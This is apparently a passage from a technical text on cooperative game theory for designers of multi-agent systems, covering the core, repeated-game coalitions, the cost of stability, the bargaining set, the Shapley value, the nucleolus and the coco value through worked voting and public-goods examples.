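Side payments remove the difference. The two members' payoffs add up to zero in every cell, so the coalition can guarantee a total of 0 with either action, and whoever gains 1 can pass it to the other. Aumann notes that α- and β-effectiveness differ as a max-min differs from a min-max. The minimax theorem makes the max-min and min-max equal when a coalition has only its total payoff to protect. Without payments, the coalition has to protect each member separately, and the outsiders can choose which one to hurt after seeing the coalition's strategy.

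Each definition has its own core, the set of payoff lists that no coalition can improve on for all its members. Coalitions can achieve more under β-effectiveness and so can object to more payoff lists, which is why the β-core is never larger than the α-core. Aumann also proves that, in a finite game, the core stays the same if one first discards lists that give some player less than that player can guarantee alone, or lists that all players could improve on together.

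### What repetition lets a group secure

Aumann concedes that α-effectiveness seems simpler at first, but repeated play gives a reason to prefer β-effectiveness. In 1961, he showed that the β-core is exactly the set of acceptable payoffs, which are also the payoffs of strong equilibria in the infinitely repeated game.

The α/β example shows why repetition helps the coalition. Players 1 and 2 can keep a running balance of their payoffs, choosing top when player 1 is behind or level and bottom when player 2 is behind. Each round then either leaves the balance unchanged or moves one unit between them, so neither is ever more than 1 unit ahead. Over many rounds both average 0, although they can't guarantee this in any single round. An agreement that gave each player −0.1 per round would not last, because they could average 0 by leaving it.

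Coalitions in a repeated game compare plans by their members' long-run average payoffs. Aumann defines "higher average" in two ways, both of which lead to the same set of payoffs. Under the looser definition, a coalition prefers a new plan if there is some probability that its members' averages are higher by a fixed margin infinitely often. Under the stricter one, the averages must be certain to stay higher from some round onward.

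Repetition can also replace side payments. In a game from Aumann's 1960 paper, player 1 can end the game with payoffs of (2, 1) or let player 2 choose between (6, 0) and (0, 6). Player 1 can guarantee a payoff of 2, and player 2 can guarantee 1. The outcomes (6, 0) and (0, 6) each leave one player below that guarantee, and both players would prefer a coin toss between them, worth (3, 3), to (2, 1). So none of the three outcomes is acceptable by itself. If side payments were possible, the players could choose (6, 0) every time and player 1 could pay player 2 half of the 6. When the game is repeated without side payments, player 2 can instead announce a plan to alternate between (6, 0) and (0, 6), which gives each player an average of 3.

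Aumann suggests in *Repeated Games* that penalties in later rounds may replace enforceable contracts, but some games have no acceptable payoffs.

Strong equilibrium also assumes that a deviating coalition can commit to a plan for all future rounds, even if its members would later want to abandon it, as Ali and Liu (2019) point out in *Coalitions in Repeated Games*. In their alternative, perfect coalitional equilibrium, a coalition can agree only on what to do now. This equilibrium requires that no coalition can gain from such an agreement at any point in the game, including during a punishment.

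This changes which punishments work. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players might threaten to defect forever if anyone defects once. But after a defection, both would prefer to return to cooperation, so they would call off the punishment. A punishment can last if it treats the players differently, for instance by requiring the player who defected to cooperate for some rounds while the other defects. The other player earns 3 in those rounds and has no reason to stop early.

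Punishing one member can be enough to break up a whole coalition. Ali and Liu illustrate this with three people choosing each month which two of them will share a room. Ann and Bella live together, which gives Bella 2 a month. Bella and Carol would both prefer to share with each other, and Bella would then get 3. If they do, Ann and Carol share from the next month onward, and Bella is left with 1. With a discount factor of at least 0.5, Bella loses at least as much later as she gains now, so she refuses Carol's offer.

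### Whether the others would do their worst

The definition of a coalition's worth assumes that outsiders would hurt its members no matter how much this reduced their own payoffs. In the examples so far, outsiders lose nothing by doing so. Players who keep their units in the public goods game are taking their dominant action, and voters who outvote a minority are choosing the alternative that gives them the larger total.

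In other games, a player who carries out a threat also loses by it. In the two-stage version of the dilemma, each player may give up 1 unit after the first stage to destroy 2 of the other's. Defecting guarantees A 1 in the first stage, but B might then destroy 2, so A can secure only −1 overall. The same is true of B. Together they can still reach 4. B has little reason to accept a division of 4.5 for A and −0.5 for B, even though it looks stable on these figures, because A would lose by carrying out the threat, and without that threat B can secure 1. Some methods of choosing a division also let a player gain a larger share through threats that would hurt that player to carry out.

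The other players may even keep helping a player who leaves. If the multiplier in the public goods game rises from 1.5 to 1.6, a contribution of 1 unit returns about 1.07 to a pair, so when one player leaves, the other two still gain by contributing as a team. The player who left gets about 2.07, more than the 1.6 from an equal division among all three. If every player expected to get this much by leaving, they would together demand 6.2 out of a total of 4.8, and no division would satisfy them all. If the remaining two also stopped cooperating with each other, the player who left would get only 1.

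The worst-case figure is still useful because it does not require a forecast of what outsiders will do. It is the least a coalition can expect, so a coalition that objects to a division on that assumption will also object on any more favourable one. A division that no coalition objects to in the worst case may still draw objections under more favourable assumptions. A designer can therefore repeat the test, assuming that the outsiders stay together and maximise their own total, and treat with suspicion any division that passes only the worst-case test.

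Whether a group can secure its worth in repeated play also depends on who sees its payments. Ali and Liu describe a firm that needs 10 units of a good in every period, each worth 1 to it, and two suppliers who can each provide all 10 at no cost. The firm and either supplier can secure 10 without the other supplier. In a single period, the firm gets everything, because if a supplier received anything, the firm and the other supplier could exclude that supplier and share the money.

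If the game is repeated with a discount factor of 2/3 and everyone sees all payments, the firm can get 4 and each supplier 3 in every period. If the firm makes a separate deal with one supplier and takes 4 or more that period, the firm keeps everything from then on. The supplier then gets at most 6 once and nothing afterwards, which is equivalent to 2 per period. That is less than the 3 it had, so the supplier refuses. If the firm takes less than 4, the others ignore the deal and the firm loses money, so the firm refuses.

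If the firm and the supplier can pay each other secretly, the punishment for making a separate deal can't depend on how they divide the money. Suppose that after any separate deal, the firm keeps everything in later periods. The firm can pay the supplier the full 10 this period, which is equivalent to 3.33 per period for the supplier, more than the 3 it would otherwise get. The firm gets nothing this period and 10 in every later period, which is equivalent to 6.67 per period, more than its 4.

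Ali and Liu prove that this holds generally. When everyone sees all payments, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible division that gives each individual more than they could guarantee themselves alone, even if it gives some larger group less than its worth. But a group that can pay its members secretly always gets at least the total it could secure as a single player. A designer who logs all payments between agents may therefore be able to sustain agreements that would collapse if the agents could pay one another secretly.

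### The cost of computing worths

A game with n players has 2ⁿ − 1 coalitions. Three players form 7, ten form 1,023 and twenty form 1,048,575. In the small games above, calculating each coalition's worth takes a few lines of arithmetic. In a Markov game, calculating it means solving a learning problem with two learners. One controls the coalition and receives its members' total reward, while the other controls everyone else and receives the negative of that total. At one hour per coalition, ten agents would take about six weeks of computing and twenty about 120 years.

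Training gives only an estimate of a coalition's worth, the total payoff it can secure whatever the outsiders do. The estimate will be too high if the outsiders have learned too little, and too low if the coalition has. A designer can bracket the true worth by freezing one side at a time. Freezing the coalition's policy and training the outsiders to minimize its total payoff gives a lower bound. Freezing the outsiders' policies and training the coalition to maximize its total payoff gives an upper bound. Each bound is only as reliable as the training of the side that is still learning.

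A group's worth also depends on the state of the game. In a shared fishery, boats that leave an agreement when fish are plentiful can secure more than boats that leave when the stock is nearly gone. An agreement that satisfies every group at the start may give some group a reason to leave later, so the designer has to estimate each group's worth at several points in the game.

The structure of a game can reduce the work considerably:

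- If all the agents are interchangeable, a coalition's worth depends only on its size, and n figures are enough.
- In a market where each buyer trades with one seller, Kaneko and Wooders define the worth of a large coalition as the total from the best way of pairing up its members. With ten buyers and ten sellers, a designer needs the worths of 100 pairs and 20 individuals.
- If the agents fall into groups that don't affect one another, the designer can analyse each group separately. Aumann shows that the core of two unconnected games consists of every combination of a payoff list from one core with a payoff list from the other. Two groups of ten then require 2,046 worths instead of more than a million.

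When no such structure exists, the designer can sample coalitions at random. If 300 randomly drawn coalitions all accept a proposed division, the designer can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of all coalitions would object. But with twenty agents, 1% is about 10,000 coalitions, and one objecting coalition is enough to break the agreement. Sampling therefore works better for estimating an average over coalitions than for showing that every coalition is satisfied. A better way to look for objections is to concentrate on likely objectors, such as groups whose members receive little under the proposal or groups that leave out only one agent.

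The designer also estimates each coalition's worth from sampled episodes of play, and the errors matter more as the number of coalitions grows. If a coalition's return varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 10, averaging 400 episodes leaves a standard error of 0.5. Among 1,023 estimates with that standard error, the largest overestimate will typically be about 1.6, which can make a stable division look unstable. Before rejecting a division, the designer should measure the objecting coalitions again with fresh episodes.

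## Testing whether any division of the gains is stable

Once a designer knows what every coalition can secure, the next step is to find out whether the players can divide their total without giving any group a reason to leave. A division is a list of payoffs a₁, …, aₙ, one for each player, and N stands for the coalition of all players. The division is in the core if it meets two conditions:

- The payoffs add up to v(N), the most that all the players can secure together.
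- For every coalition S, the payoffs of its members add up to at least v(S).

If the payoffs to a coalition S add up to less than its worth, v(S), its members can leave, secure v(S) and divide it so that each gets more. Aumann describes the core as the set of outcomes from which there is no tendency to move away.

In the public goods game, the core contains every division of the total of 4.5 that gives each player at least 1, because any pair then has at least the 2 it could secure alone. These divisions include the equal one and (2.5, 1, 1). In other games with three or more players, the core can be empty.

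### A voting game with no stable division

In Kaneko and Wooders's voting game, voters 1 and 2 want x and voter 3 wants y. With payments allowed, the worths were 20 for voters 1 and 2, 15 for either of them with voter 3, 20 for all three and 0 for a single voter. A division in the core would have to satisfy

a₁ + a₂ ≥ 20
a₁ + a₃ ≥ 15
a₂ + a₃ ≥ 15

Each payoff appears in two of these lines, so adding the lines shows that twice the total must be at least 50. The voters would need 25 but have only 20, so the core is empty.

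Whatever division the voters agree on, two of them can therefore gain by making a new deal, so the offers never have to stop. Suppose they start from (10, 10, 0). Voter 3 can offer voter 1 a payoff of 11 to vote for y, and keep 4. Voter 2, who now has nothing, can offer voter 1 a payoff of 12 to return to x, and keep 8. Voter 3 can then offer voter 2 a payoff of 9 to vote for y, and keep 6.

The payments cause this instability. If the law forbids buying votes, voters 1 and 2 choose x, and voter 3 has nothing to offer either of them, so (10, 10, 0) is stable. A designer who adds payments to a stable game can make it unstable.

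Payments do not empty the core in a variant where y is worth nothing to voter 3. A pair that includes voter 3 is then worth only 10, and (10, 10, 0) is the only division in the core. Under (14, 6, 0), for example, voters 2 and 3 could choose x together and voter 2 could pay voter 3 2, leaving them with 8 and 2. Kaneko and Wooders cite a general result that, under majority voting with payments, the core is non-empty exactly when the same alternative has the highest total value for every majority. The voters then choose that alternative and nobody pays anyone.

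### The Bondareva–Shapley theorem

Adding up the pairs' demands works for any number of players if each coalition gets a suitable weight. Give every coalition S a weight λ(S) of zero or more, so that for each player the weights of the coalitions containing that player add up to 1. One can think of each player as having one day to spend and λ(S) as the part of the day for which coalition S works together. The coalitions then produce a total of

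Σ λ(S) v(S)

Olga Bondareva proved in 1963, and Lloyd Shapley in 1967, that the core is non-empty exactly when no such timetable produces more than v(N). In the voting game, each pair can work together for half a day, which produces (20 + 15 + 15)/2 = 25. This is more than v(N) = 20, so the core is empty.

The method used for the voters proves one half of the theorem. If we multiply each coalition's inequality by its weight and add the results, each player's payoff appears with a total weight of 1, so the payoffs must add up to at least Σ λ(S) v(S). If that sum exceeds v(N), no division can satisfy every coalition.

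The other half comes from linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a sum under linear constraints. The programme that tests the core is

minimise a₁ + … + aₙ
subject to Σ aᵢ ≥ v(S) for every coalition S, where the sum is over the members of S

The core is non-empty if and only if the minimum equals v(N). Every linear programme has a dual, and whenever the programme has a solution, the two have the same optimal value. Here the dual's optimal value is the most that any timetable can produce. So if no timetable produces more than v(N), the minimum does not exceed v(N), and the payoffs that reach it are a division in the core.

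A solver usually reports the optimal coalition weights along with the payoffs. When the core is empty, the coalitions with positive weights are the ones whose demands conflict, so a designer knows which coalitions' worths to measure again.

In a three-player game where merging coalitions never lowers their total worth, only the pairs need checking, and the core is non-empty exactly when their worths add up to no more than 2v(N). *On optimal partitions, individual values and cooperative games* (2015) gives an example in which single players are worth 0, pairs 3/4 and all three 1. Merging always raises total worth in this game, but the pairs' worths add up to 2.25, which is more than 2v(N) = 2, so the core is empty. With four players there are more timetables to check. For instance, player 1 might spend a third of the day with each of the others, while those three spend their remaining two-thirds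 together.

### Paying all the players to stay

When the core is empty, someone outside the game can make it non-empty by adding money to the total. *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games* (Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues, 2009) defines the cost of stability as the smallest payment that achieves this, if the players receive it only when they all stay together. It equals the minimum from the linear programme minus v(N).

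In the voting game, the cost is 25 − 20 = 5, and with that subsidy (10, 10, 5) is the only division that satisfies everyone. Voters 1 and 2 need 20 between them, which leaves at most 5 of the 25 for voter 3, and the same reasoning limits voters 1 and 2 to 10 each. The voters choose x, which is worth 10 each to voters 1 and 2, and the whole subsidy goes to voter 3. With a subsidy of exactly 5, every pair gets just what it could secure by leaving. A subsidy of 5.3 would give each voter another 0.1, so every pair would lose by leaving.

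When a subsidy keeps cooperation stable, the sponsor has to pay it every time the game is played. A penalty for defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma is different, because nobody has to pay it as long as both players cooperate.

The subsidy needed for stability can be large. Bachrach and colleagues prove that if merging never reduces what coalitions are worth, the subsidy is at most (√n − 1) times v(N), the value all n players produce together. They also construct games that come close to this limit when there are many players. The limit is twice v(N) for nine players and nine times v(N) for a hundred. If the players are also interchangeable, a subsidy equal to v(N) is always enough. For example, when n players divide one dollar and any k of them can decide, the subsidy is n/k − 1 dollars, which is 50 cents for a majority vote among three players and 75 cents among seven.

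The linear programme has a constraint for every coalition, but a solver need not list them all. It can start with a few, find payoffs that satisfy them, and search for the coalition whose worth exceeds its members' total payoff by the most. It then adds that coalition's constraint and repeats until no coalition's worth exceeds its members' total payoff. Bachrach and colleagues show that, for games with a compact description, computing the cost is fast if the search for the most underpaid coalition is fast.

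That search can be hard even in a simple game. In a weighted voting game, each player has a number of votes, and a coalition wins if its votes reach a threshold. The test runs quickly if the votes are small whole numbers, but if they can be very large, nobody knows a fast way to decide whether a given subsidy is enough. A fast method can still approximate the smallest sufficient subsidy as closely as the sponsor likes, so a sponsor willing to pay slightly too much can avoid the difficulty.

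A charge for leaving can replace a subsidy. *Linear Production Games with Non-transferable Utilities* (2025) describes both remedies. The charge subtracts a fixed amount from what each member of a departing coalition could get. In the voting game, 5/3 per voter is enough. It lowers each pair's worth by 10/3, which reduces the pairs' combined worth from 50 to 40, exactly twice the 20 available. Nobody pays the charge if everyone stays, but somebody has to be able to collect it from those who leave.

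### Objections and counter-objections

The core rules out a division if any group can improve on it, even when the improvement would not last. In the voting game, voter 3 can win voter 1 over with a payoff of 11, but voter 2 can immediately offer voter 1 more. *The Bargaining Set for Cooperative Games* (Aumann and Maschler, 1964) proposed a weaker, three-step test that takes such replies into account.

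1. A player i objects to a player j by proposing a coalition that contains i but not j, with payoffs that the coalition can secure. Player i must get more than in the current division, and no other member may get less.
2. Player j counters by proposing a coalition that contains j but not i, again with payoffs that it can secure. Every member must get at least as much as in the current division. Anyone who was also in i's coalition must get at least what i offered.
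3. The division survives if every possible objection by one player to another has a counter-objection. The bargaining set consists of all the divisions that survive.

Player i objects to player j by claiming that j gets too much, because i could do better without j. Player j counter-objects by showing that j could also do without i and keep the same payoff. The players i wanted to recruit would do at least as well by joining j, and i might be left alone.

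The division (10, 10, 0) is not stable. Voter 3 can object to voter 1 by proposing to choose y with voter 2, who would get 11 while voter 3 kept 4. To counter, voter 1 would have to keep 10 and give voter 2 at least 11, which takes 21. Voters 1 and 2 can secure only 20 together, and voter 1 can secure nothing alone.

The only division among all three voters that survives is (25/3, 25/3, 10/3), or about 8.33, 8.33 and 3.33. Suppose voter 1 objects to voter 2 by proposing a coalition with voter 3 in which voter 1 gets 9 and voter 3 gets 6. Voter 2 can also secure 15 with voter 3. After matching the 6, voter 2 has 9 left, which is more than 8.33, so the objection fails. Other terms fail too, because voter 1 has to keep more than 8.33 and can therefore offer voter 3 less than 6.67, while voter 2 can match anything up to 6.67.

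The same balance holds between voters 1 and 3, who compete for voter 2. Voter 1 can secure 20 with voter 2 and has to keep 8.33, which leaves 11.67 to offer. Voter 3 can secure only 15 with voter 2 but has to keep only 3.33, which also leaves 11.67. So voter 1 gets 5 more than voter 3, the difference between what each could secure with voter 2. Voters 1 and 2 are worth the same with voter 3, so they get the same payoff. With a total of 20, these two conditions determine the division. The nucleolus, one of the rules for choosing a single division, gives the same result.

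Every division in the core belongs to the bargaining set, because nobody can object to it. The bargaining set is never empty, even when the core is. Iñarra, Serrano and Shimomura (2019), in *The Nucleolus, the Kernel, and the Bargaining Set*, explain that Aumann and Maschler defined several versions, and that Morton Davis and Maschler added the requirement that each player get at least what they can secure alone. Without that requirement, the bargaining set of a seven-player majority game described in the lecture notes *The bargaining set* includes a division that gives one player −1/5 and each of the others 1/5.

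This kind of stability depends on foresight. At (25/3, 25/3, 10/3), voters 1 and 2 get a combined 16.67 and could get 20 immediately by leaving voter 3 out. They refrain only if each expects that voter 3 would then lure the other away. Agents that consider only their next payoff would leave voter 3 out and split the 20.

### Players who stay in separate groups

So far, the question has been whether all the players can stay together. *Cooperative Games with Coalition Structures* (Aumann and Dreze, 1974) studies players split into separate groups, each of which divides exactly what it produces among its members. No money passes between the groups, but members can still cite what they could get by leaving with members of other groups.

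In the voting game, each pair has one division that survives objections between its own members. If voters 1 and 2 pair up, they get 10 each. If either of them pairs with voter 3, that voter gets 10 and voter 3 gets 5. The division (10, 10, 0) fails when all three negotiate, because voter 3 can object to it, but it survives when voter 3 is not a party to the agreement. Each voter's payoff in a pair is the same as in the subsidised division (10, 10, 5), so the subsidy can pay all three voters at once what each would get in a pair.

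Players may prefer to form a smaller group even if this lowers the total. Aumann and Dreze credit Maschler with an example in which single players are worth 0, pairs 8 and all three 9. If two players happen to meet without the third, they can quickly agree to take 4 each. If they invite the third, the likely result is 3 each. They could offer the third player 0.5 and take 4.25 each, but once that player joins the negotiations, the outcome is uncertain. So they leave the third player out, and the group loses 1. The core of this game is empty, and the cost of stability is 3, which would give each player 4.

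Who negotiates first therefore matters to a designer. If voters 1 and 3 meet before voter 2 arrives, they may settle on y, which lowers the total from 20 to 15. Opening negotiations only when every agent is present removes this particular risk, but agents who can communicate privately may still pair up.

Separate groups sometimes produce more in total than one large group would. Aumann and Dreze point out that acting together can be costly or illegal, or can change how people behave. For example, two farmers who share their proceeds may both work less carefully. In such cases, a designer should look for the grouping with the highest total, because Aumann and Dreze prove that only such a grouping can have a division in the core.

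People may also stay in a group for reasons they leave out of the bargaining. Aumann and Dreze describe professors who could earn more abroad but prefer to live in their own country. These professors may still mention foreign salaries when negotiating at home. If attachment to home also counted in the bargaining, the people who valued it most would be paid least, because they could not credibly threaten to leave. Everyone involved may therefore agree to ignore it.

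A designer has to test groups that cut across existing teams as well as the teams themselves. Suppose agents 1 and 2 form one team and agents 3 and 4 another, and each team produces 10. Paying everyone 5 satisfies each team on its own. But if agents 1 and 3 could produce 14 together, they would both gain by leaving. Paying them 7 each and the others 3 each removes that reason to leave. In general, a subgroup S can offer outsiders T their current payoffs x(T) to join it, which leaves S with v(S ∪ T) − x(T). The designer has to compare this amount with what S gets now, for every set of outsiders T.

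In the core, interchangeable agents in different groups must also receive equal pay. If one earned less, the better-paid agent's group could replace that agent with the lower-paid one, pay the newcomer slightly more than before and keep the rest of the difference.

### What to do with each result

If the core is non-empty, the designer should choose a division with some margin, because the worths are usually estimates. The linear programme can find such a division by maximising the smallest amount by which any coalition's total payoff exceeds its worth. In the public goods game, equal division leaves each single player 0.5 above their worth and each pair 1 above, so an estimate would have to be wrong by more than 0.5 to give anyone a reason to leave. In the variant of the voting game where y is worth nothing to voter 3, the core is the single point (10, 10, 0), so even a slight underestimate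 of a pair's worth could make an empty core look non-empty.

If the core is empty and a sponsor is available, the cost of stability is the least the sponsor must pay to keep everyone together. The sponsor should pay only if that outcome is worth more to them than the payment, and should first check whether separate teams would serve the purpose. Bachrach and colleagues extend the calculation to a chosen set of teams, and to a sponsor who cares only about keeping one particular team together.

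If the core is empty and nobody will pay, the designer can reduce what coalitions gain by leaving, for example by making agents who leave forfeit a deposit. If side payments caused the instability, banning them may restore stability, as it does in the voting game. Otherwise, the designer can propose a division from the bargaining set and see whether the agents look far enough ahead to keep to it. If they don't, it may be better to plan for separate groups than to let the agents move from one broken agreement to the next.

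### Stable divisions that are unfair

A division can satisfy every coalition and still seem unfair. For example, one surplus agent can leave every agent of its kind with nothing. Suppose two agents each own a left shoe, three each own a right shoe, and a pair sells for 10. The five can earn 20 together, but they would still earn 20 if any one right-shoe owner left, so in the core each right-shoe owner gets nothing and each left-shoe owner gets 10. If a third left-shoe owner joins, the core also includes the division that gives everyone 5.

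The bargaining set can give odd results in the other direction. In a game from *The bargaining set*, five players have one vote each, a sixth has none, and three votes win a prize of 1. The sixth player contributes nothing to any coalition, but the division that gives this player 2/7 and the others 1/7 each is in the bargaining set. Suppose one voter objects to the sixth player and proposes to share the prize with two other voters. The objector must keep more than 1/7, so at least one of those two gets less than 3/7. The sixth player can match that voter's offer, add the two remaining voters at 1/7 each, and still keep 2/7.

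### Coalitions that cannot form

Both tests assume that any coalition can form and enforce its own agreement. If no pair could make a binding agreement on payments, the offers that make the voting game unstable would not be credible.

The result can also depend on a single coalition. If voters 1 and 3 cannot communicate without voter 2, their demand for 15 no longer counts, and the core is no longer empty. It contains (5, 15, 0), for example. Voter 2 gets at least 15 in every core division, because only voter 2 can deal with both of the others. Aumann and Dreze insist that obstacles to communication, or laws against certain agreements, apply to the coalitions that players threaten to form as much as to those that do form. A designer should therefore list the groups that can reach and enforce a deal, and include only their demands in the linear programme.

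## Choosing one division and computing it by learning

The core can contain many divisions or none, but a designer who has to pay the agents needs exactly one. The Shapley value and the nucleolus each give a single division, even when the core is empty. For two players, the coco value gives a division directly from the table of payoffs, and reinforcement learners can compute it as they play.

### The Shapley value

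Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 that each player should get their average contribution. Suppose the players join one at a time in a random order, and each receives the amount by which their arrival raises the group's worth. Player i's expected payoff is then

φᵢ = Σ (|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!) × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

where the sum is over all coalitions S that leave out player i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The fraction is the probability that the members of S, and nobody else, arrive before player i.

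The table shows how much each voter adds in each of the six possible joining orders in Kaneko and Wooders's voting game. Voters 1 and 2 together are worth 20, with or without voter 3. Each of the other pairs is worth 15, and a single voter is worth nothing.

| Order of arrival | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
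| 2, 3, 1 | 5 | 0 | 15 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| **Average** | 7.5 | 7.5 | 5 |

Shapley derived the formula from four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the payoffs add up to v(N).
- **Symmetry:** payoffs don't depend on the players' names, so interchangeable players get the same.
- **Additivity:** if the players take part in two games, each player's payoff in the combined game is the sum of their payoffs in the two.
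- **Dummy:** a player who adds only their own worth to every coalition gets exactly that worth.

Only one formula satisfies all four, because every game is a weighted sum of simpler ones. In each simpler game, a particular group earns 1 if all its members are present, and nobody else makes any difference. The dummy axiom gives the others 0, and symmetry and efficiency require the members to share the 1 equally. The voting game is 20 times this game for voters 1 and 2, plus 15 times the game for each of the other two pairs, minus 30 times the game for all three voters. Additivity therefore gives voter 1 10 + 7.5 − 10 = 7.5 and voter 3 7.5 + 7.5 − 10 = 5.

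### The nucleolus

The nucleolus, which David Schmeidler introduced in 1969, starts from complaints instead of contributions. A coalition's dissatisfaction with a division is its worth minus its members' total payoff, so a positive figure means that the coalition could gain by leaving. Among the divisions of v(N) that give each player at least what they can secure alone, the procedure is as follows:

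1. Find the divisions that make the largest dissatisfaction of any coalition as small as possible.
2. Among those, find the ones that make the next-largest dissatisfaction as small as possible.
3. Continue until only one division is left.

A solver can do this with a series of linear programmes. After each one, it finds the coalitions whose dissatisfaction cannot be reduced further, holds their dissatisfaction constant, and minimises the largest dissatisfaction among the rest.

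Suppose players 1 and 2 can produce 10 together and player 3 adds nothing. The pair's dissatisfaction equals player 3's payoff, because whatever player 3 gets comes out of the pair's 10. The first step therefore gives player 3 nothing. With payoffs a₁ and a₂, players 1 and 2 have individual dissatisfactions of −a₁ and −a₂. The next step makes the larger of these as small as possible by giving each of them 5.

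In the voting game, each voter belongs to two pairs, so the dissatisfactions of the three pairs always add up to 50 − 40 = 10. The largest is therefore at least 10/3, and it is exactly 10/3 only when all three are equal. They are equal only at (25/3, 25/3, 10/3), so the procedure ends after one step.

### Why the two rules disagree

| Division | Dissatisfaction of voters 1 and 2 | Of voters 1 and 3 | Of voters 2 and 3 |
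|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value (7.5, 7.5, 5) | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Nucleolus (8.33, 8.33, 3.33) | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

The coalition of voters 1 and 2 is worth 5 more than the coalition of voters 2 and 3. The nucleolus pays voter 1 the full 5 more than voter 3. The Shapley value pays voter 1 only 2.5 more, because it averages that difference with the difference between what voters 1 and 3 are worth alone, which is zero. Voter 3 gets more under the Shapley value, but voters 1 and 2 then have a stronger reason to leave voter 3 out.

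The Shapley value can be unstable even when a stable division exists. In the variant of the game where y is worth nothing to voter 3, the core contains only (10, 10, 0). The nucleolus selects this division, since it is always in the core when the core is not empty. The Shapley value is (8.33, 8.33, 3.33), which gives voters 1 and 2 a total of 16.67 although they could secure 20 together.

Errors in the estimated worths also affect the two rules differently. If a designer underestimates the worth of the coalition of voters 1 and 2 by 1.5, voter 3's payoff rises by 1 under the nucleolus and by 0.5 under the Shapley value. The Shapley value is an average, so it is easier to estimate by sampling. A thousand random orders of twenty agents require at most 20,000 worths.

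Kaneko and Wooders object to the nucleolus because it compares the dissatisfaction of different coalitions in money, which goes beyond the original purpose of a coalition's worth. They find the Shapley value less problematic. It is a player's average contribution over all orders of arrival, and a risk-neutral player would value a random order at that average. But the players don't arrive in random order. Calling either division fair is also a problem, because fairness often depends on how rich people are, and transferable utility assumes that wealth doesn't affect their choices.

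A designer who mainly fears that groups will leave has reason to choose the nucleolus. The Shapley value suits a designer who wants to reward contributions and can prevent groups from leaving.

### The coco value for two players

With two players, the Shapley value and the nucleolus agree: each player gets their own worth plus half of the gain from cooperating. The result then depends on what each player is worth alone, and so on which threats count. Kalai and Kalai (2013), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, answer this with the coco value, short for "cooperative-competitive value". If A is the table of the first player's payoffs and B is the table of the second player's, they split the game into two parts:

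A = (A + B)/2 + (A − B)/2
B = (A + B)/2 − (A − B)/2

In the shared part, (A + B)/2, both players get the same payoff and so want the same outcome. In the competitive part, (A − B)/2, whatever one player gains the other loses. The first player's coco value is the largest entry in the shared part plus the minimax value of the competitive part, which is the most the first player can guarantee in that part. The second player's coco value is the same largest entry minus that minimax value.

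In the following game, the row player chooses top or bottom and the column player chooses left or right.

| Actions | Payoffs (row, column) | Shared part | Competitive part, for row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top, left | 0, 10 | 5 | −5 |
| Top, right | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom, left | 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bottom, right | 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The largest entry in the shared part is 5. In the competitive part, bottom gives the row player 0.5 whatever the column player does, and top always gives less. The coco value is therefore 5 + 0.5 = 5.5 for the row player and 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 for the column player. The players get these amounts by playing top and left, with the column player then paying the row player 5.5 of its 10.

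A payment rule can produce the same split. In a scheme that Kalai and Kalai compare to a business partnership, the players split their total payoff equally, and the weaker player also pays the stronger one a fixed sum, here 0.5. If the row player switches to bottom, the total falls from 10 to 1, and the row player gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 instead of 5.5. Each player now gains by raising the total, and the fixed sum doesn't change that. The scheme requires a binding agreement and needs both payoffs to be visible after play, so it doesn't work if, for example, a player can hide the cost of effort.

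Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, show how much payments can add to an agreement. Two hot-dog vendors choose between a beach with 200 customers and an airport with 80. If they choose the same place, they split the customers evenly. The first earns $3 per customer and the second $1. Without an agreement, both go to the beach and earn $300 and $100. If they can make a binding agreement but cannot pay each other, they can toss a coin for the beach and earn $420 and $140 on average. With payments, the first vendor always takes the beach and pays the second $160 to go to the airport, so they earn $440 and $240.

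### Whether threats should count

The competitive part rewards a player for being able to harm the other. Suppose A can either do nothing, which leaves both players with 0, or lower B's payoff by 3 and its own by 1. B has no choice to make. The total payoff is largest if A does nothing, but in the competitive part, causing the harm is worth (−1 + 3)/2 = 1 to A. The coco value is therefore 1 for A and −1 for B, so B pays A 1 to do nothing. In general, A receives half the difference between the loss it could cause B and the loss it would take itself.

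If B refused to pay, A would do better to keep its 1 than to carry out the threat. The threat is therefore not subgame perfect, but A still receives a payment because of it.

The coco value ignores threats that would hurt the player making them more than the other player. In an example from Kalai and Kalai, both players start with 2, and the first can reduce the second's payoff to 0. If doing so leaves the first player's own payoff unchanged, the coco value is (3, 1). If it would reduce that payoff below 0, the coco value is (2, 2). Worst-case worths lead to (3, 1) in both cases, because they leave out a threat's effect on the player who makes it.

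Kalai and Kalai prove that the coco value is the only rule that satisfies five axioms when both players know the whole game. The players' values must add up to the largest possible total. Adding a constant to a player's payoffs must add the same constant to that player's value. A player whose payoff is higher than the other's in every cell must not receive less than the other player. Adding an action that only duplicates a mixture of existing ones must not change either player's value. Finally, losing an action must never benefit the player who loses it.

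The proof shows where threats enter. One can add constants to the payoffs to make the coco value (0, 0), so the largest total payoff is 0.

1. Give the second player an extra action that pays both players 0. This cannot hurt the second player, and the largest total is still 0, so it cannot help the first.
2. Restrict the first player to the minimax strategy of the competitive part. Losing the other actions cannot help the first player either.
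3. The first player's payoff is now never below the second's, so the first player must get at least half of the total, which is 0.
4. The first player therefore got at least 0 in the original game. The same argument applies to the second player, so both get exactly 0.

The minimax strategy in the second step may hurt both players. The proof assumes that a player who is free to choose it should get at least as much as a player who has to play it.

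Kalai and Kalai defend that assumption with the example of two neighbours who share a lawn. If only one of them waters it, that neighbour gets 1 and the other gets 5. If both or neither water it, each gets nothing. The coco value is (3, 3), so the neighbour who doesn't water pays the other 2. If the second neighbour's sprinkler breaks, the first would still water the lawn to get 1, and without a payment the second would get 5. If the rule ignored the first neighbour's threat to leave the lawn dry, each neighbour would gain by breaking their own sprinkler first. The coco value remains (3, 3) when one sprinkler is broken, so neither neighbour has a reason to break theirs.

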